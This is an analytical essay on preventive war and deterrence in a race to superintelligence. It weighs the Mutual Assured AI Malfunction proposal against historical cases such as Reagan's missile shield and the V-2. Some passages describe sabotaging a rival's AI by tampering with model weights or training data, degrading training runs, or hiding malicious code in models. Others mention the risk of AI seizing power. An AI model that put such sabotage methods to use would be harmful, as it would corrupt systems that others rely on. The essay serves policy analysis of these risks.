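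Truman's restraint is weak evidence about convinced leaders, since his advisers doubted that the bombs he had would win a war. Eisenhower's is much stronger evidence, because he believed in the weapon, had enough of it, considered attacking and decided against it. Still, he could count on deterring the Soviet Union later, which by definition would be impossible against a rival with a decisive advantage. He also could not expect to win without widespread destruction, whereas people who expect superintelligence to bring dominance often imagine that it could disarm an enemy without a long war.

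### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. He and his co-authors, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, think great powers would try to stop a rival from getting superintelligence first. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Under MAIM, unlike in preventive war, the attacker targets an AI project and begins with the mildest measures.

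The attacker would start with espionage, for instance by reading the messages of a rival's researchers. Covert sabotage would come next. Insiders might tamper with a model's weights or training data, and hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished system performed worse than expected. Training is unpredictable enough that the victim might blame bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If covert methods failed, the attacker could launch open cyberattacks on power stations or chip cooling systems. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The most extreme step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

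Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the leading powers. No state can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. To make the situation safer, they want states to tell one another how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI systems might do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, to keep its secrets from foreign officials. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres.

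China would risk a nuclear crisis to wreck an American data centre only if it thought the project inside could end its independence, and the threat would deter Washington only if Washington thought so too. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay the American programme by at least six months, and then another 60 per cent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. The exact figures are guesses, but he is sceptical of each step for a different reason, and the doubt about China's belief alone cuts the total by almost a third.

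The two governments might not come to believe in a decisive AI advantage at the same time. If only the leading state believed in it, that state would race and nobody would try to stop it. If only the state behind did, it might attack what its rival regarded as an ordinary business, and the rival would see the attack as unprovoked. MAIM depends on both governments believing, but that is also when both have the most reason to race.

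An American promise not to abuse superintelligence would face the commitment problem because, as Delaney notes, once the United States had a decisive advantage, nobody could hold it to a promise not to overthrow China's government. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. Delaney suggests that Washington could build the promise into its AI by training the system to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a replacement without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check the training, because by the time it could test the promise in practice it would be too late.

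Reliable sabotage can substitute for war. In the earlier example, suppose that sabotage stopped the shift in power, so that the declining state still had a 0.6 chance of winning later. It could then threaten a future war worth 3 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.4, and peace with sabotage would be worth up to 2.4, less the cost of the sabotage. That is better than the 2.0 it could expect from war if the sabotage costs less than 0.4. If the sabotage worked only half the time, peace would be worth at most 1.7, and war would be the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, admit that Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might similarly prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

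### Objections to MAIM, and replies

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas progress in AI is gradual. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford puts a clear red line first among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. Delaney adds that the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving China an obvious moment to intervene.

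Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a usable threshold for sabotage. They think it would be justified if a large fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. They also think deterrence can work when the threshold is somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested this by bringing down the US power grid.

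A vague red line probably works better for cyberattacks than for AI research. An enemy that blacks out a country knows it has done something hostile, but an AI company may let its systems do slightly more of the work each month without anyone deciding to cross a line. The coding agents that Rendall and colleagues regard as an early stage of an intelligence explosion already play a large part in AI engineering, and the proposed line lies somewhere between their present role and full autonomy.

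A state must also be able to see what its rival is doing and act in time. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks a recursion might finish within days or weeks, too fast for an outsider to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years in most projections. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. Their reply is partly fair, but a government that had publicly threatened to attack at a certain point would feel more pressure to act on bad intelligence than one that had made no threat.

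Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, centres his criticism on this. His paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes an earlier essay in which he and two colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side scrutinising the other almost to the point of paranoia. He also thinks MAIM gets the nuclear analogy backwards, because nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, while MAIM rests on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they never meant the two systems to work alike. They say MAIM relies on prevention, as the United States does with Iran's nuclear programme, and so does not need retaliation or even proof of who carried out an attack.

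Iran is a poor example for their purpose because it has no nuclear weapons. The United States could bomb Iranian enrichment plants without expecting Iran to destroy American cities. China and the United States would have to consider that danger from the first missile, and perhaps from the first serious cyberattack. Delaney observes that direct conflict between nuclear-armed rivals has so far remained limited, and that AI data centres support so much of the economy and the armed forces that the victim might see an attack on them as the start of a larger war.

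Mazarr and his colleagues also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter. A state that stops its programme for fear of sabotage has already lost it, so it might as well carry on and hope that its rival doesn't act. Delaney suggests a partial answer, that a state worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI work, so the other state would gain something by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. To deter by punishment, however, the attacker would have to threaten more harm than the loss of the programme, which means escalating towards war.

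Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Developers might also protect a system by training it across many separate sites or moving the work underground. Delaney replies that compute is still concentrated and quite easy to damage, and that dispersing it would take long enough for a rival to catch up. He adds that an attacker need not destroy the machines if it can persuade their owner that it has hidden malicious code in the models, because no army would then trust those models with anything important.

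On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, and that the attacks disrupted banking and other digital services. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) counts all three as targets and calls the attacks the first documented case of a military operation deliberately aimed at commercial data centres. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that analysts saw them as a new kind of war. But Iran was already at war, its targets were commercial cloud services in a third country, and nobody has suggested that it was trying to stop a superintelligence. The strikes show that cheap drones can reach a data centre, which was the least doubtful part of MAIM, and they make such attacks less unthinkable,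 but they do not show how a nuclear power would respond to one on its own soil.

### Whether data centres should be easy to attack

Mazarr proposes the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely and stay roughly level in AI. Each would also harden and disperse its data centres until an attack seemed futile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, along with the means to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They would neither race for AGI nor try to hold it back.

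Mazarr is confident because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment that lets one country dominate the rest. If he is right, no country's chance of winning a later war falls far enough to justify attacking now, and hardening data centres removes a temptation to strike. He accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but thinks leaders will be able to see that progress is gradual.

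If a leader did foresee a decisive advantage, the effect of hardening would depend on how damaging the leader thought a war would be. In the example above, a state that could not sabotage its rival would go to war if the damage were 0.4, but would accept its decline if the damage were 1.5. The higher figure is more realistic for the United States and China because both have nuclear weapons. That favours Mazarr's approach, unless a leader thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as nuclear war or expects to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might well expect to keep it limited, especially if it used conventional missiles or cyberattacks.

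In the Perry World House collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller explains that leaving data centres open to attack may reassure a rival and protecting them well may deter it from attacking, but a government cannot do both with the same buildings. He thinks the United States should at least remove its most tempting vulnerabilities, and notes that its AI industry is large and varied enough to be a difficult target. Private firms own much of that industry, and they may resist paying for protection against a danger they do not believe in.

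### The protection that disbelief gives

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely to begin as an attempt to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. The American debate after 1945 was about keeping a monopoly, since Groves, Russell and Anderson all wanted to act before the Soviet Union could match the United States. MAIM concentrates on attacks to prevent a monopoly. A country that had just built a superintelligence and believed in its power would have a motive to stop others and perhaps a safe way to do it, which Truman never had.

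Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who do not believe in superintelligence are unlikely to go to war over it. Mueller reaches a related conclusion from deterrence theory, writing that how fast AI approaches AGI matters less to peace than what decision-makers believe about it. China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, attacking would only spoil their plan.

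This leaves people who advise governments with an awkward choice between explaining to policymakers how much powerful AI could change and mostly leaving the subject alone. The newsletter Import AI raises the question in discussing later work on the same topic. Mueller urges the United States, as the country in the lead, to avoid overselling the military potential of AGI, but concedes that AI companies have a louder voice and good commercial reasons to exaggerate. Delaney, by contrast, advises anyone who wants MAIM to work to make China more aware of the dangers of a race.

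Hendrycks and Khoja think it is unrealistic to hope that rivals will stay ignorant. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology, and Chinese analysts can read the same public warnings as American ones. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers some support. It suggests that even a sceptic may plan for a preventive attack in case the believers are right. Its author, Jacob Stokes, doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, but he recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing it. He also thinks Washington should consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China makes a surprise breakthrough.

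Disbelief is also a fragile protection against preventive attack, because one demonstration can end it. Stalin ignored his spies' reports for years, then reorganised Soviet industry around the bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. A leader who first took superintelligence seriously when a rival was about to build it would have to decide within weeks whether to attack, without agreed inspections or practice in reading the rival's signals. Persuading that leader earlier would allow time to develop both, but it would also lengthen the period in which an attack looked worthwhile. The effect of an early warning would probably depend on whether it emphasised what the technology could do for its owner or how easily the owner could lose control of it.

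## Weapons that leaders trusted and experts doubted

Unlike the leaders who weighed preventive war, whose bombs worked, some leaders have trusted weapons that did not work or that engineers were decades from building. The best-documented case is Ronald Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. It is an odd case because Reagan hoped the shield would make nuclear weapons useless and offered to share it with the Soviet Union.

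### The speech of March 1983

Reagan announced his plan for missile defence on television on 23 March 1983. According to *The Star Wars Speech* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004), 80 per cent of the speech was about rearming against the Soviet threat. Near the end, he said that the threat of retaliation had kept the peace, but that he wanted to be able to destroy missiles in flight. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme, called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), began in 1984, and critics called it Star Wars.

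Reagan had discussed nuclear policy with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 11 February. According to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*, White House aides then secretly turned the ideas from that meeting into policy. Secretary of State George Shultz and Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger learned the full plan only in mid-March, and George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, learned of it five days before the speech. A participant recalled in SpaceNews that the objections at that stage were mainly about process, such as whether to warn the allies.

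White House insiders told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that Reagan had avoided normal channels because he expected his government's experts to reject the idea. The newspaper also reported that nobody had asked the Joint Chiefs, the State Department or the Defense Department for advice on the speech. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* gives a milder account, in which Reagan had raised the general idea with Weinberger and the Chiefs, and a panel of White House science advisers had been lukewarm. Both accounts may be right, since the Chiefs could have discussed missile defence without knowing the president was about to announce it.

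Most congressional leaders heard about Reagan's missile-defence plan on the afternoon of the speech announcing it, Time reported. An American diplomat interviewed by ADST, an oral-history association, described the plan as a "bombshell" in Europe, where governments thought Washington had changed a shared nuclear policy without asking them. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, saw an advance copy of the speech and told Shultz, "You will be opening a new phase in the arms race", according to the Nuclear Museum.

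### What the physicists found

The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for physicists in the United States, commissioned a study of the lasers and particle beams that SDI's supporters expected to destroy missiles. The study's members were hard to dismiss as outsiders because several worked at weapons laboratories. They also had access to classified information and the cooperation of SDI's director, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*.

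In April 1987, *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and others, concluded that most of the crucial parts of directed-energy weapons needed to improve by several powers of ten. The best chemical lasers had reached about 200 kilowatts and needed at least a hundred times as much power. Excimer lasers, a newer type that uses short-lived molecules, had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules. A ground-based weapon would need pulses of at least 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times as much energy.

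Bloembergen and his colleagues said that even in the best circumstances it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" to make an informed decision about beam weapons, though they did not call them impossible. They also thought it might be easier and cheaper for an attacker to add decoys, redesign missiles or attack the lasers than for the defender to build the system.

Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, published a 70-page paper challenging the report. The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* reported that the only technical challenge had come from Canavan and Lowell Wood of Livermore, both of whom worked on SDI. A fairer criticism is that the study did not review in detail the interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them, or estimate what a full system would cost. The Center for History and New Media puts American spending at more than $60 billion by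 the end of the century, without producing a working system. The total probably includes the programmes that replaced SDI after 1993.

### Alarm in Moscow

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet reaction to the planned American missile shield from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. Soviet leaders immediately accused Washington of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. An imperfect shield would be little use against a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. The United States was also modernising its nuclear forces and about to put new missiles in Europe, so the shield looked like part of a larger plan.

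The alarm over Reagan's plan took time to affect Soviet weapons programmes. Kataev's notes on about 20 meetings of the Military Industrial Commission in the third quarter of 1983 mention nothing connected with it. A group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov judged that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

The defence industry was more enthusiastic than the scientists, because the American programme gave it a reason to ask for money. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and the other for weapons in space. They were meant to give the Soviet Union the technology for its own defence by 1995, in case it needed one. Podvig finds that most of the projects were older than SDI. Engineers had been working since 1976 on Skif, an orbital laser for attacking satellites. The government now ordered a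 launch in 1986, although the spacecraft would be little more than a mock-up.

### Reykjavik, October 1986

In September 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to suggest a quick meeting. The National Security Archive (2006), which publishes declassified records, finds that American officials expected the meeting only to prepare for a later summit. They had missed how much Gorbachev wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, as Reagan did.

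The two men met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Gorbachev opened by proposing that each side halve its long-range nuclear arms and that both remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. For ten years they would also keep to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed only a small ground-based defence, and would confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory.

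That afternoon Reagan proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles and offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of its defences. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer of sharing seriously, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Americans would not even let the Soviet Union have milk factories, he said, and sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits.

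Reagan was in effect offering the remedy Tan proposes for races, guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. He seems to have meant it, but he could not bind the presidents who would be in office when the shield was ready, and Gorbachev could not enforce the promise.

On Sunday morning Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on medium-range missiles, largely because Gorbachev gave way. Neither side would keep any in Europe, and each could keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviets in Asia and the Americans on their own territory. They could not agree on missile defences. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, Reagan points out that countries kept their gas masks after outlawing poison gas, and says countries would need something similar if anyone rebuilt nuclear weapons. The leaders were ready to go home with nothing, but their foreign ministers went on drafting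 after the session ended.

The last session began at about 3.25 p.m. Both sides' texts would halve strategic arms within five years. Over the next five, the American text would eliminate all ballistic missiles, and the Soviet text all strategic arms, including bombers. As they tried to reconcile the two, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

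Gorbachev then returned to his demand that testing stay in the laboratory. He would not sign if the United States could test parts of its defence in space, because people in Moscow would call him a fool for cutting missiles while the Americans built a shield. Reagan replied that he had promised the public not to give up SDI, and that engineers would eventually have to work outdoors. He asked Gorbachev to accept the American wording as a personal favour. Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and they left a little before seven, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the session. Reagan wrote in his diary, which Klein quotes, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell."

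Reagan's faith in the shield helped bring him close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. He could imagine giving up every missile because he expected the shield to protect against a cheat or a madman. But it also made him refuse the last condition dividing him and Gorbachev, that SDI stay in the laboratory for ten years. He had told Gorbachev that SDI would need less than ten years, and if that had been true, the condition would have caused a serious delay. The APS physicists thought a decade might not be enough even to judge whether the beams could work. They had submitted their report to the SDI organisation on 25 September, just over two weeks before the summit, but it was still awaiting classification review, and there is no sign that Reagan knew its conclusions. The limit would still have hindered the programme, because some of the research required tests outside a laboratory.

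The two governments might not have carried out an agreement anyway. Carlucci recalls in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Reagan afterwards told the Joint Chiefs to plan for the elimination of ballistic missiles by 1996, without a bigger budget. According to the National Security Archive, the Chiefs answered that this would require much more spending on conventional forces. The formal directive after the summit left out the abolition of all nuclear weapons.

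### Why Moscow did not match the shield

Gorbachev had told Reagan that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily, and his scientists had advised him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply. He still gave up a great deal to restrain it, which Podvig explains partly by domestic politics. Soviet political leaders doubted that they could control their own defence industry, which wanted to build a similar system, and limits on American defences would have weakened the industry's case. They also knew how unpredictable complicated military systems could be.

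Two days after the summit, the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee, asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting programmes reached the Defence Council in July 1987 and relied mostly on proven, relatively inexpensive technology:

- Engines that burned out sooner would give the defence less time to hit a rising missile.
- Missiles would rotate or carry heat-absorbing material, so that a laser would take longer to burn through.
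- A heavy missile could carry eight second stages instead of one, creating many targets early in the flight.
- Interceptors launched from aircraft or from the ground could destroy the satellites on which the shield depended.

With these plans, Soviet leaders could cut their missiles without first stopping SDI. In 1987 they stopped insisting on limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating medium-range missiles. Support for a Soviet version of SDI collapsed. Officials cancelled the weapon-related experiments on the Skif mock-up before its launch in May 1987, and a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

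Podvig finds little support for the claim, made by some of Reagan's admirers, that SDI won the Cold War by confronting Moscow with a race it could not afford. Most of the Soviet projects never went beyond paper, and the expensive ones had started before SDI. He concludes that SDI made arms control harder and strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted a confrontation. Kataev's papers are better evidence about weapons programmes than about Gorbachev's private fears, so they do not rule out that the prospect of a new competition influenced him. But they show that SDI did not discourage Soviet investment in missiles. In 1990 Soviet engineers twice tested a gliding warhead designed to evade defences, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to newer American defences.

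### The V-2

Hitler was slow to believe in the V-2, a ballistic missile that could carry about a tonne of explosive some 300 kilometres. The German army developed it at Peenemünde under General Walter Dornberger and the engineer Wernher von Braun. In July 1943, with the war turning against Germany, they showed Hitler a film of a launch, and he gave the rocket top priority. Dornberger recalled in his memoirs that Hitler asked for a ten-tonne warhead and 2,000 rockets a month. When Dornberger warned him not to expect an annihilating weapon, Hitler shouted that he wanted annihilation.

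The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the V-2 programme cost about two billion marks, or half a billion dollars at the time. That was a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project, but Germany had a much smaller economy. From September 1944 the army fired about 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp, and killed some 5,000 people. The missile was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Together, the missiles carried less explosive than Allied bombers dropped on Dortmund in one day in March 1945.

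After British bombers hit Peenemünde in August 1943, the SS moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen and used concentration camp prisoners as labour. About 20,000 prisoners died in the camps of the Mittelbau-Dora system. Neufeld attributes at least half of those deaths to V-2 production, so more people died making the missile than in attacks with it.

Hitler was wrong about what the V-2 could do for Germany, but ballistic missiles did become decisive weapons once they carried nuclear warheads. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both rushed to recruit the engineers who had built the V-2.

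### Perón's bottled energy

On 24 March 1951 Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, announced that his scientists had achieved controlled fusion, which would release the energy of a hydrogen bomb slowly enough to generate power. He said that Argentina would sell the energy in bottles, like milk. Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, had done the work in a laboratory that Perón gave him on an island in a Patagonian lake. In 1952 a committee that included the physicist José Antonio Balseiro watched Richter's experiments and found no evidence of nuclear reactions, and the government shut the project down.

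Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, did not believe Perón's announcement, but it led him to think about how magnetic fields might hold a gas hot enough for fusion. By July the Atomic Energy Commission had given Princeton $50,000 to study his design. Soviet physicists had proposed a magnetic reactor the year before, and participants later recalled that the news from Argentina hurried their government's approval, which came in May. Perón's claim had drawn attention to a technology that American and Soviet scientists already thought possible, but neither government was racing Argentina.

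### How leaders come to overrate a weapon

In all three countries an enthusiast could make his case directly to the leader. Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, urged missile defence on Reagan in person in September 1982. Direct access isn't always harmful. Roosevelt also heard of the atomic bomb through a friend, but he waited for his scientists' findings before committing large resources. Reagan announced his goal four years before the most thorough outside assessment appeared.

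Secrecy kept critics from correcting mistakes. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth that the X-ray laser, a weapon powered by a nuclear explosion, was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons programme at Livermore, thought this was badly exaggerated, but the laboratory's director would not let him send a correction. More than three years later the APS physicists found that nobody had yet shown a militarily useful X-ray laser was possible. Sound projects need secrecy too, so a leader cannot judge a programme's merit by how closely its staff guard it.

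Desperation best explains Hitler's trust in his weapon, because by 1943 he needed one that could reverse the war. Reagan was not desperate in that sense, but he hated having only the threat of mass slaughter to protect his country, and the shield offered an alternative. Each man had a strong reason to want his weapon to work before he had much evidence that it would.

A rival must respond to what a believer might do, whether or not the belief is true. Soviet scientists could calculate that SDI's missile shield would leak, but not whether a president who trusted it would take more risks in a crisis, or what else the research might produce. A rival would face the same uncertainty about a leader who expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, even though experts dispute that it would. Soviet leaders had heard from their own scientists for years that SDI was unlikely to work, yet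 they still made limits on it a condition of disarmament. They dropped the condition only when they had an affordable countermeasure, which suggests that a rival may need one more than it needs proof that the weapon will fail.

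## Warnings about superintelligence and the call for an AI Manhattan Project

Much of the case for racing to superintelligence came from people who wanted nobody to build it, or not yet. Edward Teller, by contrast, urged missile defence on Reagan because he wanted it built. The people warning about superintelligence had to explain how powerful it would be to show why it would be dangerous, and some of their listeners concluded that they should get it first.

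### From warning to race

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, describes how this happened among investors and company founders. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, to which Thiel donated. Elon Musk and researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the safety movement why their campaign would not encourage the research they feared. Both knew the objection and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. Some of these companies might have appeared anyway, but leading advocates have since said they regret helping to launch them.

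Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the same reasoning to governments in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024. He accepts that people may lose control of AI during an intelligence explosion, and argues that the United States must therefore win the race.

Aschenbrenner writes that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what even an ordinary lead can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. They won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were rapid. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones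 could sabotage an enemy's missiles and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

He then argues that China could win. By his estimate, Chinese AI chips in 2024 cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which a determined government could afford. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms but guarded them so poorly that Chinese spies could easily steal them.

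Aschenbrenner rejects the AI treaty that many safety advocates hope for. He writes that if the American and Chinese governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently. Arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads and so gained little by cheating, whereas a state that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage. He therefore wants the United States to build a lead of about two years, which would let it pause for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe. Once it was sure to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology.

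His point about treaties is the strongest part of the argument, and it matches the game theory, in which a larger prize makes restraint harder. But it applies mainly to the final stage of a race. Governments might still agree on limits earlier, while both are years from the goal, just as a ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have had to come before the first test.

The offer to China is much weaker because of the commitment problem. Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defences, and China would have a strong reason to act before such an offer arrived. Aschenbrenner himself expects rivals to have "a big incentive" to disable each other's computing clusters before one of them pulls ahead.

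The risk of theft also does not support simply going faster. If Chinese spies can copy American algorithms, extra spending on American research speeds up both countries until the laboratories are secure. Aschenbrenner sees this and treats security as urgent, but the American commissioners who recommended a race five months later emphasized other matters.

### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, listed as its first key recommendation that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which followed six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses.

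The commissioners proposed that Congress let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for American defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Neither measure concerned the security of the laboratories or control of the finished system.

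They defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The addition describes something closer to superintelligence, so Congress could not have used the definition to tell when the project had succeeded.

The commissioners published very little evidence that China was racing. The full report, at nearly 800 pages, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The commissioners described heavy Chinese subsidies for AI, as well as for computer chips, aircraft, batteries and robots. These subsidies are good evidence of industrial ambition but not of a project to build AGI. China's 2017 national AI plan set a similar industrial goal of leading the world by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan.

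One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". He may have had evidence he could not disclose, because the Commission receives classified briefings and puts some of its findings in a secret annex. But *Against Racing to AGI* cites a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its spending supported the claim. American politicians have been wrong about a race before, in the late 1950s, when many warned of a "missile gap" although the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles.

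The next year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reasoned in much the same way about quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption that protects digital communications. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), it asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. The Commission wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build a code-breaking machine and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This presumption is hard to disprove, because anyone who holds it can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

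It is unclear whether the commissioners got the idea of an AGI race from Aschenbrenner. *Against Racing to AGI* mentions reports that his essays influenced policy circles in Washington and notes that the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI plan.

### Whether to persuade governments

Two months after the Commission's report, Landau-Taylor argued that safety advocates were about to repeat with governments the mistake they had made with entrepreneurs. If they convinced Washington that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to companies, the government would "drive research and development for military purposes", as it had with every powerful technology for a century, rather than regulate AI to a halt. Landau-Taylor expects the same researchers to continue their work in military laboratories.

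The atomic and hydrogen bombs fit this prediction well, but governments expected to control those weapons. Landau-Taylor does not separate belief in AI's power from fear of losing control of it, and a government that thought its own system would almost certainly kill its citizens would have no reason to start a military programme. The company founders' conduct is better evidence, because many of them feared loss of control and built AI anyway, partly because they trusted themselves more than whoever would otherwise build it. A president could easily think the same about China. But a government, unlike a start-up, can restrict every developer in its territory and negotiate with other states. Landau-Taylor has shown a serious danger in persuading governments, but his prediction is too certain.

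Landau-Taylor also thinks that slowing AI down would not help, because American institutions are getting worse and a later government would handle the technology less well. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replied that slower development would leave more time to notice warning signs and correct mistakes in controlling AI. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more precisely that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them, so they reach every level knowing less about safety. Landau-Taylor's argument works only if institutions are declining quickly enough to outweigh this, and he does not try to measure either effect.

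Some people who fear losing control of AI think military involvement might be an improvement. If a government took charge of the work, perhaps by nationalising the companies, there would be fewer projects and so fewer chances of an accident or deliberate misuse. Governments can also be more patient than firms that answer to investors. But a few officials would then control AI and might abuse that power, and competition between companies would become competition between hostile states. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams lower the risk of disaster and greater enmity raises it.

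Government control would also have to stop the technology from spreading. Washington slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and of missiles somewhat, but it failed to contain strong encryption. Training an advanced AI system takes large, visible facilities, as making nuclear weapons does, but the finished model is a file, like encryption software, and a thief can copy it. So control would probably work best early, before many groups had capable models, but that is when officials are least likely to think it necessary.

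Other advocates think political will is the main shortage, and that more research will achieve little while officials ignore what researchers already know. AI companies have not adopted many of the basic precautions that experts agree on. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that the risk of AI seizing power would fall from about 45 per cent with roughly today's efforts to 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. He later raised the lower figure to about 19 per cent.

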